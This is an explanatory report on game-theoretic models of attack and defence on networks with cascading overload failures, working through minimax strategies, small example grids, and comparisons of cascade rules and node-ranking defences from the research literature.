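# Attacker-defender games on networks with cascading failures

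## The game in outline: networks, budgets, and fixed or random choices

An attacker-defender game on a network is a mathematical model of sabotage and protection. One player wants to disrupt a service that reaches its users through a network, the other wants to keep it running, and neither has the resources to act everywhere. In the version with cascading failures, damage can also spread without further attacks, so a few well-chosen attacks may cut off far more users than they affect directly.

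The usual example is a power grid, drawn as nodes joined by lines. Source nodes are power stations, consumer nodes (called load nodes in many papers) are places that need power, and the remaining nodes only pass power along. Shakarian, Lei and Lindelauf (2014), in *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure*, set up the game on a network of this kind. Before the attack, the defender may harden up to k_d nodes (the defence budget), which makes a direct attack on them fail. The attacker may destroy up to k_a nodes (the attack budget), together with the lines attached to them. In practice, both budgets are small relative to the size of the grid. A defender can rarely harden everything, because even a software patch can require downtime that customers notice.

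The payoff is the number of consumer nodes that no longer have a path to any source after the attack and any further failures have ended. The attacker tries to maximize this number and the defender tries to minimize it.

The further failures are the cascade. Power that used to flow through a destroyed node shifts to other lines, and any line pushed past its capacity also fails. Suppose two parallel lines each carry half of a town's supply, and each can take 50% more than its normal load. If an attack destroys one, the other has to carry double its normal load, so it fails too and the town loses power. In the model of Shakarian and his co-authors, even a hardened node can fail this way, because hardening protects it from attack but not from overload.

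Cascades can happen without an attacker. Continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after voltage rose fast and generators disconnected one after another, according to the expert panel's final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. The summary on ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page lists oscillations and gaps in voltage control among many interacting causes. This mechanism differs from that of the two overloaded lines, and any single cascade rule covers only some of the ways a grid can fail.

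### Fixed plans, random plans and how to score them

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The grid game is zero-sum because every consumer node ends up either connected or cut off, so the two counts always add up to the same total. *Modelling Network Resilience* (Gutowski, Junosza-Szaniawski and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related game for telecommunication networks, which has no overloads but counts surviving and lost nodes in the same way. In that game, the defender places controllers at some nodes, the attacker deletes others, and a node survives if it can still reach a controller.

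Treating the game as zero-sum is a simplification. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that an attacker may also care about the cost of mounting an attack or the propaganda value of the target, neither of which need matter much to the defender. The simplification is a cautious one, because the defender plans against an opponent whose only aim is to maximise the damage.

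A deterministic strategy, also called a pure strategy or a fixed plan, is one set of nodes chosen with certainty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over sets of nodes, from which the player draws the set to use. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who study the placement of sensors against intruders in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, state that each draw produces one complete configuration and that no sensor is ever fractionally deployed. The same holds for hardening, so a mixed strategy does not spread the budget thinly over every node. On any given day a node is either protected or unprotected, and the attacker can be more or less uncertain about which.

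With random choices, the payoff becomes an expected payoff, the average over all the draws weighted by their probabilities. A best response is the choice that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. The exploitability of a defence is the expected payoff to an attacker who has worked out the defender's strategy and plays a best response to it. Usage varies, and *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), for instance, counts only the excess over what perfect play would concede, so that a perfect strategy scores zero. The full expected payoff is more convenient here because it is a number of consumers.

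A minimax strategy makes the opponent's best achievable expected result as small as possible. For the defender, this is the mixed strategy with the lowest exploitability. The attacker's minimax strategy guarantees the most expected damage whatever the defender does. With fixed plans, the damage the attacker can guarantee is usually less than the lowest limit the defender can put on it. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) explains that with mixed strategies the two amounts are equal in any finite two-person zero-sum game. This common amount is the value of the game. The notes to the book's later edition credit the theorem to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann.

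### Three hubs

A small example without cascades illustrates these ideas. Three hubs, A, B and C, supply 10, 6 and 4 consumers respectively, and each consumer has only one hub. The attacker hits one hub and the defender hardens one. If they choose the same hub, the attack fails. Otherwise, all consumers of the attacked hub lose their supply.

The obvious fixed plan is to harden A. An attacker who expects this hits B and cuts off 6 consumers. The other two fixed plans leave A open, so the attacker hits A and cuts off 10. A predictable defender therefore loses at least 6.

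No pair of fixed choices is stable, either. If the defender hardens A, the attacker prefers to attack B. If the attacker chooses B, the defender prefers to harden B, and the attacker then switches back to A. Lin and colleagues prove the same point for their sensor game with an even smaller example, which has two separate routes and one perfect sensor. The attacker always wants to take the route without the sensor, and the defender always wants to move the sensor to that route.

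Now let the defender harden A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − a and so gains 10(1 − a) on average. The corresponding figures for B and C are 6(1 − b) and 4(1 − c). The attacker will pick whichever of the three is largest, and the way to keep the largest down is to make them all equal to some common amount V. That gives a = 1 − V/10, b = 1 − V/6 and c = 1 − V/4. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1,

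3 − V(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 1,

and so V = 120/31, or about 3.87. The probabilities come out at 0.613 for A, 0.355 for B and 0.032 for C.

No other mix does better, because any other mix must harden at least one hub with lower probability than this one does, and the attacker can gain more than 3.87 by attacking that hub. Randomising the defence thus cuts the guaranteed loss from 6 to 3.87, a little over a third, with the same budget of one hardened hub.

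Randomising helps the defender only if the probabilities are well chosen. A defender who hardens each hub with equal probability loses 6.67 consumers on average to an attack on A, which is worse than not randomising. Hardening A, B and C in proportion to their size, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reduces the loss to 5. If the defender splits all the probability between A and B in the best way, an attack on either gains only 3.75 on average, but the attacker can always take C's 4 consumers instead. The defender avoids this guaranteed loss by hardening C about one time in 31.

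The attacker's minimax mix is less intuitive because it targets the smallest hub, C, almost half the time. It hits A with probability 0.194, B with 0.323 and C with 0.484. Multiplying each probability by the number of consumers at stake gives about 1.94 for every hub (10 × 0.194, 6 × 0.323 and 4 × 0.484). Without any defence, the attacker would expect to cut off three times that number, or 5.81 consumers. Hardening any one hub saves 1.94 of them and leaves 3.87.

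| | Harden A | Harden B | Harden C | Minimax defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.87 |
| Hit B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.87 |
| Hit C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.87 |
| Minimax attack | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

Defenders tend to favour the valuable nodes and attackers the neglected ones in other examples too. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) reports average equilibrium strategies from 1,000 simulations of a computer network. With three nodes, the defender's probabilities were 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, while the attacker's were 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39.

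In larger games, a linear program can find the mix if the list of possible sets is short enough to write down.

### Why the minimax attacker cannot tell good defences from bad

Every fixed choice that the minimax defence uses with positive probability does equally well against the minimax attacker, as the bottom row of the table illustrates. In the example the defence uses all three hubs, so all three fixed plans lose exactly 3.87 to that attacker. This includes the plan of always hardening C, which would lose 10 to an attacker who knew of it.

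The minimax attacker guarantees a loss of at least 3.87, the value of the game, so no fixed defence can lose less against it. The minimax defence loses exactly 3.87 against this attacker, and its loss is a weighted average of the losses of the fixed plans it draws from. Since none of those plans can lose less than 3.87, the average can equal 3.87 only if each of them loses exactly that much. *Game Theory, Alive* gives the general version for both players, along with its converse: if neither player can improve on the choices they already use against the other's strategy, both strategies are optimal.

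The restriction to choices with positive probability is needed. Suppose hub C feeds 3 consumers instead of 4. The best defence then never hardens C. It hardens A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375, because an attack on C gains at most 3, while an attack on A or B gains 3.75. The minimax attacker never attacks C either. Against this attacker, always hardening A and always hardening B both lose 3.75, as the general fact requires, but always hardening C loses 7.5 because it leaves both A and B unprotected.

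A trial against the minimax attacker can expose a plan that wastes its budget on the wrong nodes, but it therefore gives the same score to a careful random mix and to any fixed plan in that mix. The mix and the fixed plan score differently only when the attacker best responds to the defence. In that case, always hardening A loses 6, while the minimax defence still loses 3.87.

All these figures are averages, and a defender might care about more than the average. When the attacker hits A, the minimax defence loses all 10 consumers with probability 0.387 and none otherwise. A defender who always hardens A never loses more than 6 in a single attack. Someone who considers a loss of 10 catastrophic but a loss of 6 merely bad could reasonably prefer the fixed plan. The theory accounts for this preference only if the payoff reflects how bad each outcome is, which a plain count does not do because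 it gives every lost consumer the same weight.

### Budgets, and what the attacker can see

In the three-hub game, hardening a second hub halves the value of the game from 3.87 to 1.94, while giving the attacker a second hit, with only one hub hardened, doubles it to 7.74. The effects are this simple because each consumer depends on one hub, so the damage from separate hits adds up. Damage does not simply add up on a real network, where a consumer with two sources loses nothing if only one fails but everything if both do. Two hits can therefore do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, and a cascade can increase the total further.

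What each side knows when it chooses matters as much as the budgets. In simultaneous play, neither side sees the other's actual choice before making its own. The defender may have done the hardening months earlier, provided that the attacker cannot tell where. In a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defence before choosing. A model needs to specify exactly what the attacker sees, and Lin and colleagues distinguish between observing the actual configuration and observing only the probabilities. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) uses the second case, in which the defender commits to a mixed protection strategy and the attacker then best responds.

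For the three hubs, learning the defender's probabilities does not help the attacker, because every attack gains 3.87 against the minimax defence. Korzhyk and colleagues note that finite zero-sum games in general have the same solution whether the players move simultaneously or one player's mixed strategy is observed first. When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, the order of play can matter a good deal. In a small example from the same paper, a player who gets 1 in simultaneous play gets 2.5 by committing publicly to a coin toss.

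The random defence is better than the best fixed plan only if the attacker cannot see the draw. An attacker who sees which hub the defender has hardened causes a loss of 6 when it is A and 10 when it is B or C, which averages 7.55 under the minimax probabilities. Always hardening A, the best fixed plan, limits the loss to 6, so the defender should choose it if the draw cannot be kept secret. The attacker also depends on secrecy, since a defender who knew the target in advance would harden it and lose nothing.

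Which case is realistic depends on the network and the kind of hardening. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that attackers may act without costly surveillance, especially where security measures are hard to see and no insider is available. For example, an attacker can see a new wall around a substation from the road but usually cannot see a software patch.

Research on the game has produced three main approaches to defence. In the first, the defender ranks the nodes by a measure of importance, such as the number of shortest paths from sources to consumers that run through them, and hardens the highest-ranked ones. In the second, the defender assumes that the attacker will see the defence, and computes which fixed set of nodes to harden so that the attacker's best response does the least damage. In the third, the defender draws the set at random with the minimax probabilities and keeps the draw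 secret.

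## How a cascade is modelled and scored

All three approaches require calculating how many consumers a given attack cuts off under a given defence. This was easy in the three-hub example because only the hub that the attacker hit failed. With cascades, the number depends on how load moves through the network and what breaks under it. Shakarian and colleagues give every line a load and a capacity, repeatedly remove lines whose load exceeds their capacity until none are overloaded, and then count the consumers left without a source.

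### Load, capacity and payoff

Every consumer draws one unit of power from its nearest source, where distance is the number of lines on the shortest path. If several sources are equally near, the consumer draws an equal share from each. If several shortest paths lead to the same source, that share divides equally among them. The load on a line is the total that all consumers draw through it. For the line between nodes i and j,

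load(ij) = Σ_t Σ_{s in N(t)} σ(s,t | ij) / ( |N(t)| × σ(s,t) ).

Here t runs over the consumers, and N(t) is the set of sources nearest to t. We write σ(s,t) for the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ(s,t | ij) for the number of those paths that use the line ij.

The capacity of a line is (1 + α) times its load in the intact network. The capacity margin α is the same for every line. If α = 0.5, each line can carry 50% more than its normal load. Shakarian and colleagues use this formula as a stand-in for the actual capacities, which they expect a real operator to know.

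The failure operator, F, removes every line whose load exceeds its capacity. The loads on the remaining lines then change, because some shortest paths have gone and consumers may have to turn to other sources. Capacities stay the same. Applying F again may remove more lines, and the cascade ends when an application changes nothing. Each earlier application removes at least one line, so a network with |E| lines needs at most |E| + 1 applications. F* stands for the whole sequence.

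If the attacker chooses the set V_a and the defender hardens the set V_d, the payoff is

p(V_a, V_d) = disc( F*( G − (V_a − V_d) ) ).

V_a − V_d is the set of attacked nodes that the defender did not harden. The model removes these nodes and their lines from the network G before it first applies F. The function disc counts the consumers with no path to any source when the cascade ends. A consumer that the attacker destroys directly also counts as cut off, and one of the proofs in the same paper relies on this reading.

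### The two-feeder network

Suppose sources S1 and S2 feed a hub, h, through relays r1 and r2, and h feeds four consumers. Every consumer is three lines from both sources, so it draws half a unit from each. Each line on the path from a source to h carries a load of 2, and each line from h to a consumer carries a load of 1.

At α = 0.5, the feeder lines have a capacity of 3. If the attacker destroys r1, all four consumers draw their full unit from S2, which puts a load of 4 on the lines from S2 to r2 and from r2 to h. Both lines fail in the first application of F. All four consumers lose their supply, although the attacker destroyed only one node, which carried half the supply.

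At a margin of α = 1, each feeder line has a capacity of exactly 4. A line fails only when its load exceeds its capacity, so the second feeder holds and the payoff is 0. The attack cuts off four consumers if α is below 1 and none otherwise.

A bigger attack can do less damage. Suppose that at α = 0.5 the attacker destroys r1 and one consumer. The other three consumers draw 3 units through the second feeder, which is just within its capacity, so the payoff is 1, compared with 4 for destroying r1 alone. If the defender has hardened that consumer, the attack on it fails, the load returns to 4, and everyone loses power. Hardening a node can therefore increase the damage from a particular attack. Hardening cannot help an attacker who plays a best response, because the attack budget is only an upper limit and such an attacker would have attacked only r1.

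*Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) uses this effect as a defence. In simulated networks of 5,000 nodes with 50% spare capacity, destroying the 0.1% of nodes with the highest loads set off a cascade that left about 6% of the nodes in the largest connected group. When Motter switched off a suitable share of the least loaded nodes straight after the attack, about 60% remained in that group. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) also allows some load to go unserved, and derives the minimum that must remain unserved after several nodes fail at once. In the two-feeder network, disconnecting one consumer would save the other three, but the 2014 game doesn't allow this because the defender acts only before the attack.

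### What came from earlier overload models

The capacity formula comes from *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002). In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, and the load on a node is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. A node fails permanently when its load exceeds (1 + α) times its initial load. Motter and Lai measure damage by the size of the largest connected group of nodes after the cascade, as a share of its size before.

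Motter and Lai found that removing a single node could bring down much of a network if a few nodes carried far more load than the rest. In simulated networks of this kind with about 5,000 nodes, removing the most loaded node at α = 0.2 shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Networks in which every node had exactly three links had no cascades, even at α = 0.05.

Shakarian and colleagues base their failure operator on a different model, from Crucitti, Latora and Marchiori's *A model for cascading failures in complex networks* (2004). In this model, an overloaded node stays in the network, but its lines become less efficient in proportion to the overload, and traffic moves to better routes. Damage is the fall in the average efficiency of the connections between nodes. α is also defined differently, with capacity equal to α times the initial load, so their α = 1.5 corresponds to α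 = 0.5 in this report.

The 2014 rule is still closer to Motter and Lai on one important point, because an overloaded component never recovers. It differs from both earlier models in that lines overload instead of nodes. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) also uses a line-based version of the Motter–Lai model. It gives an example at α = 0.5 in which the overloads are strongly nonlocal, so looking only near the first failure would miss them.

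The choice between permanent failure and reduced efficiency greatly affects the results. Both early papers use the same map of the western United States grid, with 4,941 nodes. Motter and Lai report that removing one heavily loaded node can reduce the largest connected group to less than half its original size, even when every node has 100% spare capacity. Crucitti and colleagues report that removing the most loaded node reduces efficiency by 15% with 50% spare capacity and by 30% with 10% spare capacity. The two papers measure different things under different rules, so their figures do not conflict, but a damage figure from one cascade model is a poor guide to the figure another would give.

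Permanent failure also has a mathematical advantage, because a cascade may never settle if components can recover. *Modeling Cascading Failures in the North American Power Grid*, by Kinney, Crucitti and colleagues, describes how traffic can move from an overloaded path to a second one, overload that, and return to the first once it has recovered, so the efficiency of the whole network oscillates. In the 2014 model, lines can only disappear, so each pair of attacker and defender choices leads to one final network and one payoff.

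Kinney and colleagues distinguished sources from consumers before Shakarian and colleagues, who present the distinction as the new part of their cascade model. Kinney and colleagues divided 14,099 substations into those that generate, transmit and distribute power. In their model, each distribution substation draws on every generator, however far away, and the load on a node is the number of most efficient paths from generators to distribution substations that pass through it.

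This difference matters for the two-feeder network. If we count every source–consumer pair, r2 lies on the same four paths before and after the attack on r1, so it never overloads. The cascade in the 2014 model happens because each consumer has a fixed demand and moves all of it to the nearest sources it can still reach. Fixed demand seems the more natural assumption for electricity, since a town does not use less power when one of its two suppliers fails. Drawing only on the nearest source is harder to defend. Kinney and colleagues note that modern grids often send power hundreds of kilometres, and physical power-flow models do not use shortest paths.

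### Choices built into the formulas

Hardening that does not protect against overload can achieve little in the two-feeder network. Suppose the defender hardens r2 at α = 0.5. If the attacker destroys r1, the lines on both sides of r2 fail from overload, leaving r2 intact but disconnected. Hardening h does not help against this attack either. Destroying any one of S1, S2, r1, r2 and h cuts off all four consumers, so a fixed defence that leaves any of the five open does not reduce the worst case. In a footnote, Shakarian and colleagues suggest that hardening without overload protection fits an attack on a grid's control systems followed by a physical cascade.

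The capacity formula gives a backup line that carries no load in the intact network a capacity of (1 + α) × 0 = 0, whatever the margin. Suppose a third source, S3, joins h by a route one line longer than the two feeders. No consumer uses it at first, because S1 and S2 are nearer. When r1 goes down at α = 0.5, the first application of F removes the second feeder. The consumers then turn to S3, and the second application removes all the lines between S3 and h, because their load of 4 exceeds their capacity of 0. Even at α = 100, this route would fail as soon as consumers needed it. A real operator would build such a route for this situation, so the model overstates the damage in networks with dedicated backup lines. A defender who relies on the model would see no value in hardening the nodes along those lines.

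*Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures* (2016) finds that, for a fixed total spare capacity, a system is most robust when every line has the same amount, and that a margin proportional to load can be significantly worse. However, Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan (2026), in *TANGCO*, explain that equal allocation is optimal when a failed component's load spreads evenly over all surviving components. They state that no optimal allocation is known for load that passes only to neighbouring nodes.

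The result does not hold for the two-feeder network. At α = 1, its eight lines have 12 units of spare capacity in total. Sharing these equally gives each line 1.5 units, so a feeder line can carry 3.5. That is too little to take over when the other feeder fails, and all four consumers lose power. Under the proportional rule, they would have kept it. Equal sharing puts half of the spare capacity on the lines from h to the consumers, which do not need it.

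All consumers have the same demand and the same weight in the payoff. Weighting consumers differently in the count would be easy, but a node representing a city should also draw more power than one representing a village, and that difference in demand would change the loads and capacities throughout the network. The payoff also does not depend on how long an outage lasts.

The order of failures involves another assumption, although it makes no difference to the payoff in this example. F removes all overloaded lines at the same moment. If the line from S2 to r2 failed slightly earlier, the line from r2 to h would carry nothing and would survive. In a network with more alternative routes, sparing a line in this way could affect who keeps their supply.

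### Two generic rules

Such games also cover services other than electricity. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, a review by Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), describes three families of cascade models. In the first, failures spread between systems that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. In the second, threshold models, a component fails when enough of its neighbours have failed. The third family is overload models, which include the 2014 model.

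Cunningham and Tucker (2024), in *Mitigating Cascading Effects in Large Adversarial Graph Environments*, study the attacker-defender game with one threshold rule and one overload rule, both simple enough to apply to many kinds of network. Under the threshold rule, each node v has a threshold φ_v between 0 and 1, and fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches φ_v. Researchers have used variants of this rule to model banks that hold each other's assets and the spread of influence in social networks.

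The overload rule is close to that of Motter and Lai. Every pair of nodes exchanges something along the shortest path, and a node fails when the number of shortest paths through it, excluding those that start or end there, exceeds its capacity. Capacities come from data or from a probability distribution and always exceed the initial load. Even a node with no initial load therefore has some capacity, which avoids the zero-capacity problem of the 2014 model.

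Under both rules, hardening works as in the 2014 game, but the payoff differs. Cunningham and Tucker use the share of all nodes that fail, including those the attacker destroys directly, and count sources, relays and consumers equally.

The table applies the rules to single attacks on the two-feeder network, which has nine nodes, with nothing hardened. Every threshold is one half.

| Node attacked | 2014 model, α = 0.5: consumers cut off | 2014 model, α = 1: consumers cut off | Threshold rule: nodes failed | Node-overload rule: nodes failed |
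|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 or r1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| h | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| One consumer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the threshold rule, destroying r1 also makes S1 fail, because r1 is its only neighbour. The hub survives, since only one of its six neighbours has failed. If the attacker destroys h instead, all four consumers fail, as do both relays, which have lost half their neighbours, and then the sources fail too. The result is very sensitive to the threshold. If every threshold were one sixth, losing a single consumer would make h fail, and the rest of the network would follow. This might describe panic among banks reasonably well, but it does not fit a power grid, which does not collapse when one customer disconnects.

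The node-overload rule never causes a cascade in this network because there is only one route between any two nodes. Removing a node eliminates the paths through it instead of rerouting them, so no surviving node gains load. Destroying h leaves all four consumers without power, but they don't count as failed under the rule because none of them is overloaded. The attack therefore counts as one failed node out of nine, the same as destroying a single consumer.

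The measure of damage can therefore hide a blackout even if the cascade rule is right. The size of the largest connected group, which Motter and Lai use, has a similar weakness when only some nodes are sources. After the cascade from r1 at α = 0.5 in the 2014 model, h and its four consumers remain connected. They are five of the nine original nodes, so by this measure more than half the network survives, but none of the five has power.

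The rules also differ in where failures can occur. Under the threshold rule, each new failure must be next to an earlier one. In the 2014 model, the line from S2 to r2 fails after the attack on r1, although it touches neither r1 nor any of its neighbours. Irsoy and colleagues use an overload rule that is also local, in which a failed node divides its load equally among its surviving neighbours. Under this rule, the load of r1 would pass to S1 and h, and would reach the second feeder only if one of those also failed. A defender who expected damage to spread this way would look for weak nodes around r1, but in the 2014 model the line that fails may be on the other side of the hub.

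## The case for protecting the highest-ranked nodes

The simplest way to defend a network is to score every node by its traffic or number of connections and harden the k_d nodes with the highest scores. The defender needs only a map of the network, and doesn't have to estimate how many nodes the attacker can hit, what the attacker wants or how much of the defence the attacker can see. The choice is easy to explain to whoever pays for it. If the budget grows, the defender hardens the next node on the list, whereas an optimal plan may have to change, because the best four nodes to harden may not include all of the best three.

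The main argument for protecting the highest-ranked nodes is that they are the ones likely to start large cascades. Motter and Lai reason that removing a lightly loaded node barely changes the loads elsewhere, so further overloads are unlikely. Crucitti and colleagues conclude that only a small minority of nodes can trigger the collapse of a whole network, and that these are among the most heavily loaded. If so, a defender who hardens that minority removes most of the attacker's good targets.

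The argument is exact when the attacker can hit only one node. Shakarian and colleagues point out that the payoff is then zero if the defender has hardened that node, and otherwise does not depend on which other nodes are hardened. The best fixed plan against an attacker who sees it is therefore to rank the nodes by the damage their loss would cause and harden the top k_d. Always hardening A in the three-hub game is an example. For single attacks, the case for ranking by load or connections depends on whether these scores put the nodes in roughly the same order as damage would.

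In some games, the highest-ranked nodes are also the ones where an attack does the most damage. *Attack Resilient Interconnected Second Order Systems* (2019) studies a game without cascades in which each player chooses one node. The damage rises with the number of neighbours the attacked node has. If the defender moves first, the equilibrium choice is the node with the most neighbours.

### Nodal load and other scores

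Shakarian and colleagues define the load on a node i as

load(i) = Σ_s Σ_t σ(s,t | i) / σ(s,t),

where s runs over all sources, t runs over all consumers, and σ(s,t | i) is the number of shortest paths from s to t that pass through i. The load-based defence hardens the k_d nodes with the highest nodal load. Its inventors say that it is not necessarily a best response, but they expect it to protect the nodes that an attacker would consider critical.

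Nodal load counts every source in full, unlike the line load that drives the cascade. A consumer with two sources therefore contributes twice as much to nodal load as a consumer with one.

Degree and betweenness are two common, more general scores. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. Its betweenness counts the shortest paths through it between all pairs of other nodes, including those that are neither sources nor consumers. Degree is quicker to compute on a large network, and *Analysis of Complex Network Attack and Defense Game Strategies* (Fu and Shi, 2025) uses it partly because earlier work found that the two scores are correlated.

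Cunningham and Tucker describe a composite score that combines degree, betweenness, closeness (how near a node is to all the others) and eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly. A statistical rule sets the weight of each measure.

The table compares three scores with the damage from single attacks on the two-feeder network. Each node's load includes paths that start or end at that node, since sources and consumers would otherwise score zero.

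| Node attacked | Degree | Betweenness | Nodal load | Consumers cut off, α = 0.5 | Consumers cut off, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 6 | 26 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| r1 or r2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| S1 or S2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One consumer | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three scores rank the hub first, and so would any average of them. At α = 1, the hub is the right node to harden. Hardening it reduces the worst loss a single attack can cause from four consumers to one, while hardening any other node leaves that loss at four.

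At a margin of α = 0.5, hardening the same hub achieves nothing, because the attacker can destroy a relay instead. No other single hardened node helps either, so the ranking is no worse than any other fixed plan. But the scores are the same at both margins, so a defender who looked only at them could not tell that hardening the hub was useless.

### When a low-ranked node does more damage

Protecting the highest-ranked node can be worse than another fixed plan. Suppose the network also has a separate source, Q, that supplies six more consumers, each by a direct line. The nodal load is 6 at Q and 8 at the hub, so the load-based defence with a budget of one hardens the hub. The attacker then destroys Q and cuts off six consumers. If the defender had hardened Q instead, the attacker could have cut off at most four. This holds at any capacity margin.

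The ranking is wrong because it counts each of the hub's four consumers twice, once for each source. A second source should make a consumer safer, but here it makes the hub look more important. Ranking nodes by the power that passes through them, 4 units at the hub and 6 at Q, would have given the right order.

In a cascade, the damage from losing a node also depends on what overloads next, so a node's rank can understate that damage. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Attack-defense game modeling framework from a vulnerability perspective*, removed each node in turn from a standard 57-node test grid and simulated the cascade. They compared each node's share of the total damage with its share of the total degree, betweenness and initial power. With 50% spare capacity, node 14 accounts for 6.1% of the damage but only 0.8% of the betweenness, and node 16 for 4.3% of the damage but only 0.1%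 of the betweenness. Averaging the three scores can still misrank nodes. Node 15's average share is 4.8% and node 14's is only 1.9%, although losing node 14 does more damage.

Their results also show that a ranking's usefulness depends on spare capacity. The average score gives the same five top nodes at every margin. With 10% to 50% spare capacity, only one or two of these are among the five most damaging nodes, but with 80% or more, four of them are. As in the two-feeder network, the scores predict the damage better when there is enough spare capacity to limit the cascade, so the ranking is least reliable when cascades are most dangerous.

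Shakarian and colleagues found a significant number of nodes with low load and high payoff in the grid they tested, which they suggest is why the load-based defence did worse than the minimax mix against an attacker who responded to the defence. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) reports that lines with high betweenness tend to take part in cascades, but that the betweenness of the first line to fail only weakly predicts how severe the cascade will be. High scores may even mislead defenders if an attacker can choose where to spread the damage next. In the simulations of *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018), defending nodes with low betweenness always worked better than defending nodes with high betweenness.

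### What betweenness leaves out

*Betweenness Centrality is not a Network Resilience Metric* (Bhagat-Conway, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the definition of betweenness, because the score depends on how many shortest paths use a link or node, while the damage from losing it depends on the alternatives, including longer routes that no shortest path uses.

He illustrates this with three invented road networks of 168 nodes each. The first is a grid of streets with one diagonal shortcut, which has a betweenness of 1,296. If the shortcut closes, drivers take a slightly longer route. The second has a mainland and an island joined by a single bridge. If the bridge closes, nobody can reach the island, yet the bridge's betweenness is 1,280, slightly lower than the shortcut's. The third network adds another, longer bridge. Losing the first bridge now matters much less, but its score is still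 1,280, and the new bridge scores zero because no shortest path uses it.

The 2014 cascade model has a similar limitation because it gives unused backup lines no capacity. In that model, adding the longer route would leave the shorter one just as critical as before. Comparing rankings with simulated damage can therefore make betweenness look better than it is if the simulation also ignores backup routes.

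Bhagat-Conway acknowledges that the empirical evidence is mixed. He cites one study in which removing nodes with high betweenness was a very effective way to break up social and communication networks, and another in which metro stations with high betweenness tended to have many alternatives. Both findings are compatible with his argument. Betweenness can be a good guide on networks where busy nodes are hard to bypass, but the score does not show whether they are.

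### Games with a short menu of strategies

An attacker can rank the nodes the same way the defender does and avoid those at the top. Several network-science papers study this by limiting each player to a few ready-made strategies, typically "choose the highest-ranked nodes" and "choose nodes at random", which gives a game with two rows and two columns. The full game is usually far too big to write down, since a player who may choose any 50 of 100 nodes has about 10^29 sets to choose from. *Protecting Infrastructure Networks* (2023) also argues that this limit is realistic, because many decision makers choose from only a few options.

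*Attacker-defender game from a network science perspective* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. It analyses a zero-sum game on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have far more neighbours than most nodes. In equilibrium, the attacker almost always chooses targets at random. The defender protects the hubs as long as they do not cost much more to protect than other nodes. If costs rise steeply enough with a node's importance, the defender also chooses at random.

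Fu and Shi examine how the result depends on the value of the hubs. They simulate scale-free networks of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of about 6. Attacking or defending a node takes one unit of resources per neighbour, and each player has 2,500 units. A node's value is its degree raised to the power θ. Under the "preference" strategy, a player draws nodes at random with probabilities proportional to the square of their degree. An attack succeeds on any undefended node. Nodes cut off from the main body of the network also count as lost, but the model does not include overloads.

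The table gives the total value lost, averaged over 50 networks.

| Attacker's choice | Defender's choice | θ = 0.8 | θ = 1.0 | θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 986 | 1,429 | 2,292 |
| Random | Preference | 1,065 | 1,470 | 1,972 |
| Preference | Random | 869 | 1,466 | 2,816 |
| Preference | Preference | 465 | 669 | 1,006 |

At θ = 1.2, favouring hubs is better for the defender whatever the attacker does, and the attacker responds by choosing targets at random. At θ = 0.8, random targeting is better for the attacker whatever the defender does, and the defender's best reply is to protect nodes at random too. At θ = 1.0, no pair of choices is stable, and the minimax defence uses the random strategy about 96% of the time.

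Cost explains much of this pattern. Hubs are expensive to protect in this game, so the preference strategy protects only about 20% of the nodes, compared with 41% for the random strategy. At θ = 1.0 a node's value equals its cost, and favouring hubs has a clear benefit only when their value rises faster than their cost. In the 2014 game every node costs the same to harden, which is the most favourable case for protecting the highest-ranked nodes.

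Fu and Shi also let the two players value nodes differently. A defender whose own θ is high enough can favour hubs without knowing how the attacker values them, and an attacker whose own θ is low enough can choose at random without knowing the defender's values. On a network without pronounced hubs, three of the four combinations give nearly the same result, so the choice of strategy matters much less for both players.

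Chaoqi, Yangjun and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-defense game for critical infrastructure considering the cascade effect*, sort the nodes into classes, and the players divide their resources among the classes instead of choosing individual nodes. When both players use pure strategies, the defender protects the nodes with a high ratio of effect to cost, and the attacker targets the others. When they use mixed strategies, the cascade adds another equilibrium strategy for the attacker, which depends on the network's structure.

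In *Robustness Analysis of Multilayer Infrastructure Networks Based on Incomplete Information Stackelberg Game* (2024), the defender hides some links, so the attacker ranks the nodes using a false map of the network. Hiding links makes the network more robust when there are no cascades, but with cascades, robustness depends mainly on overloads.

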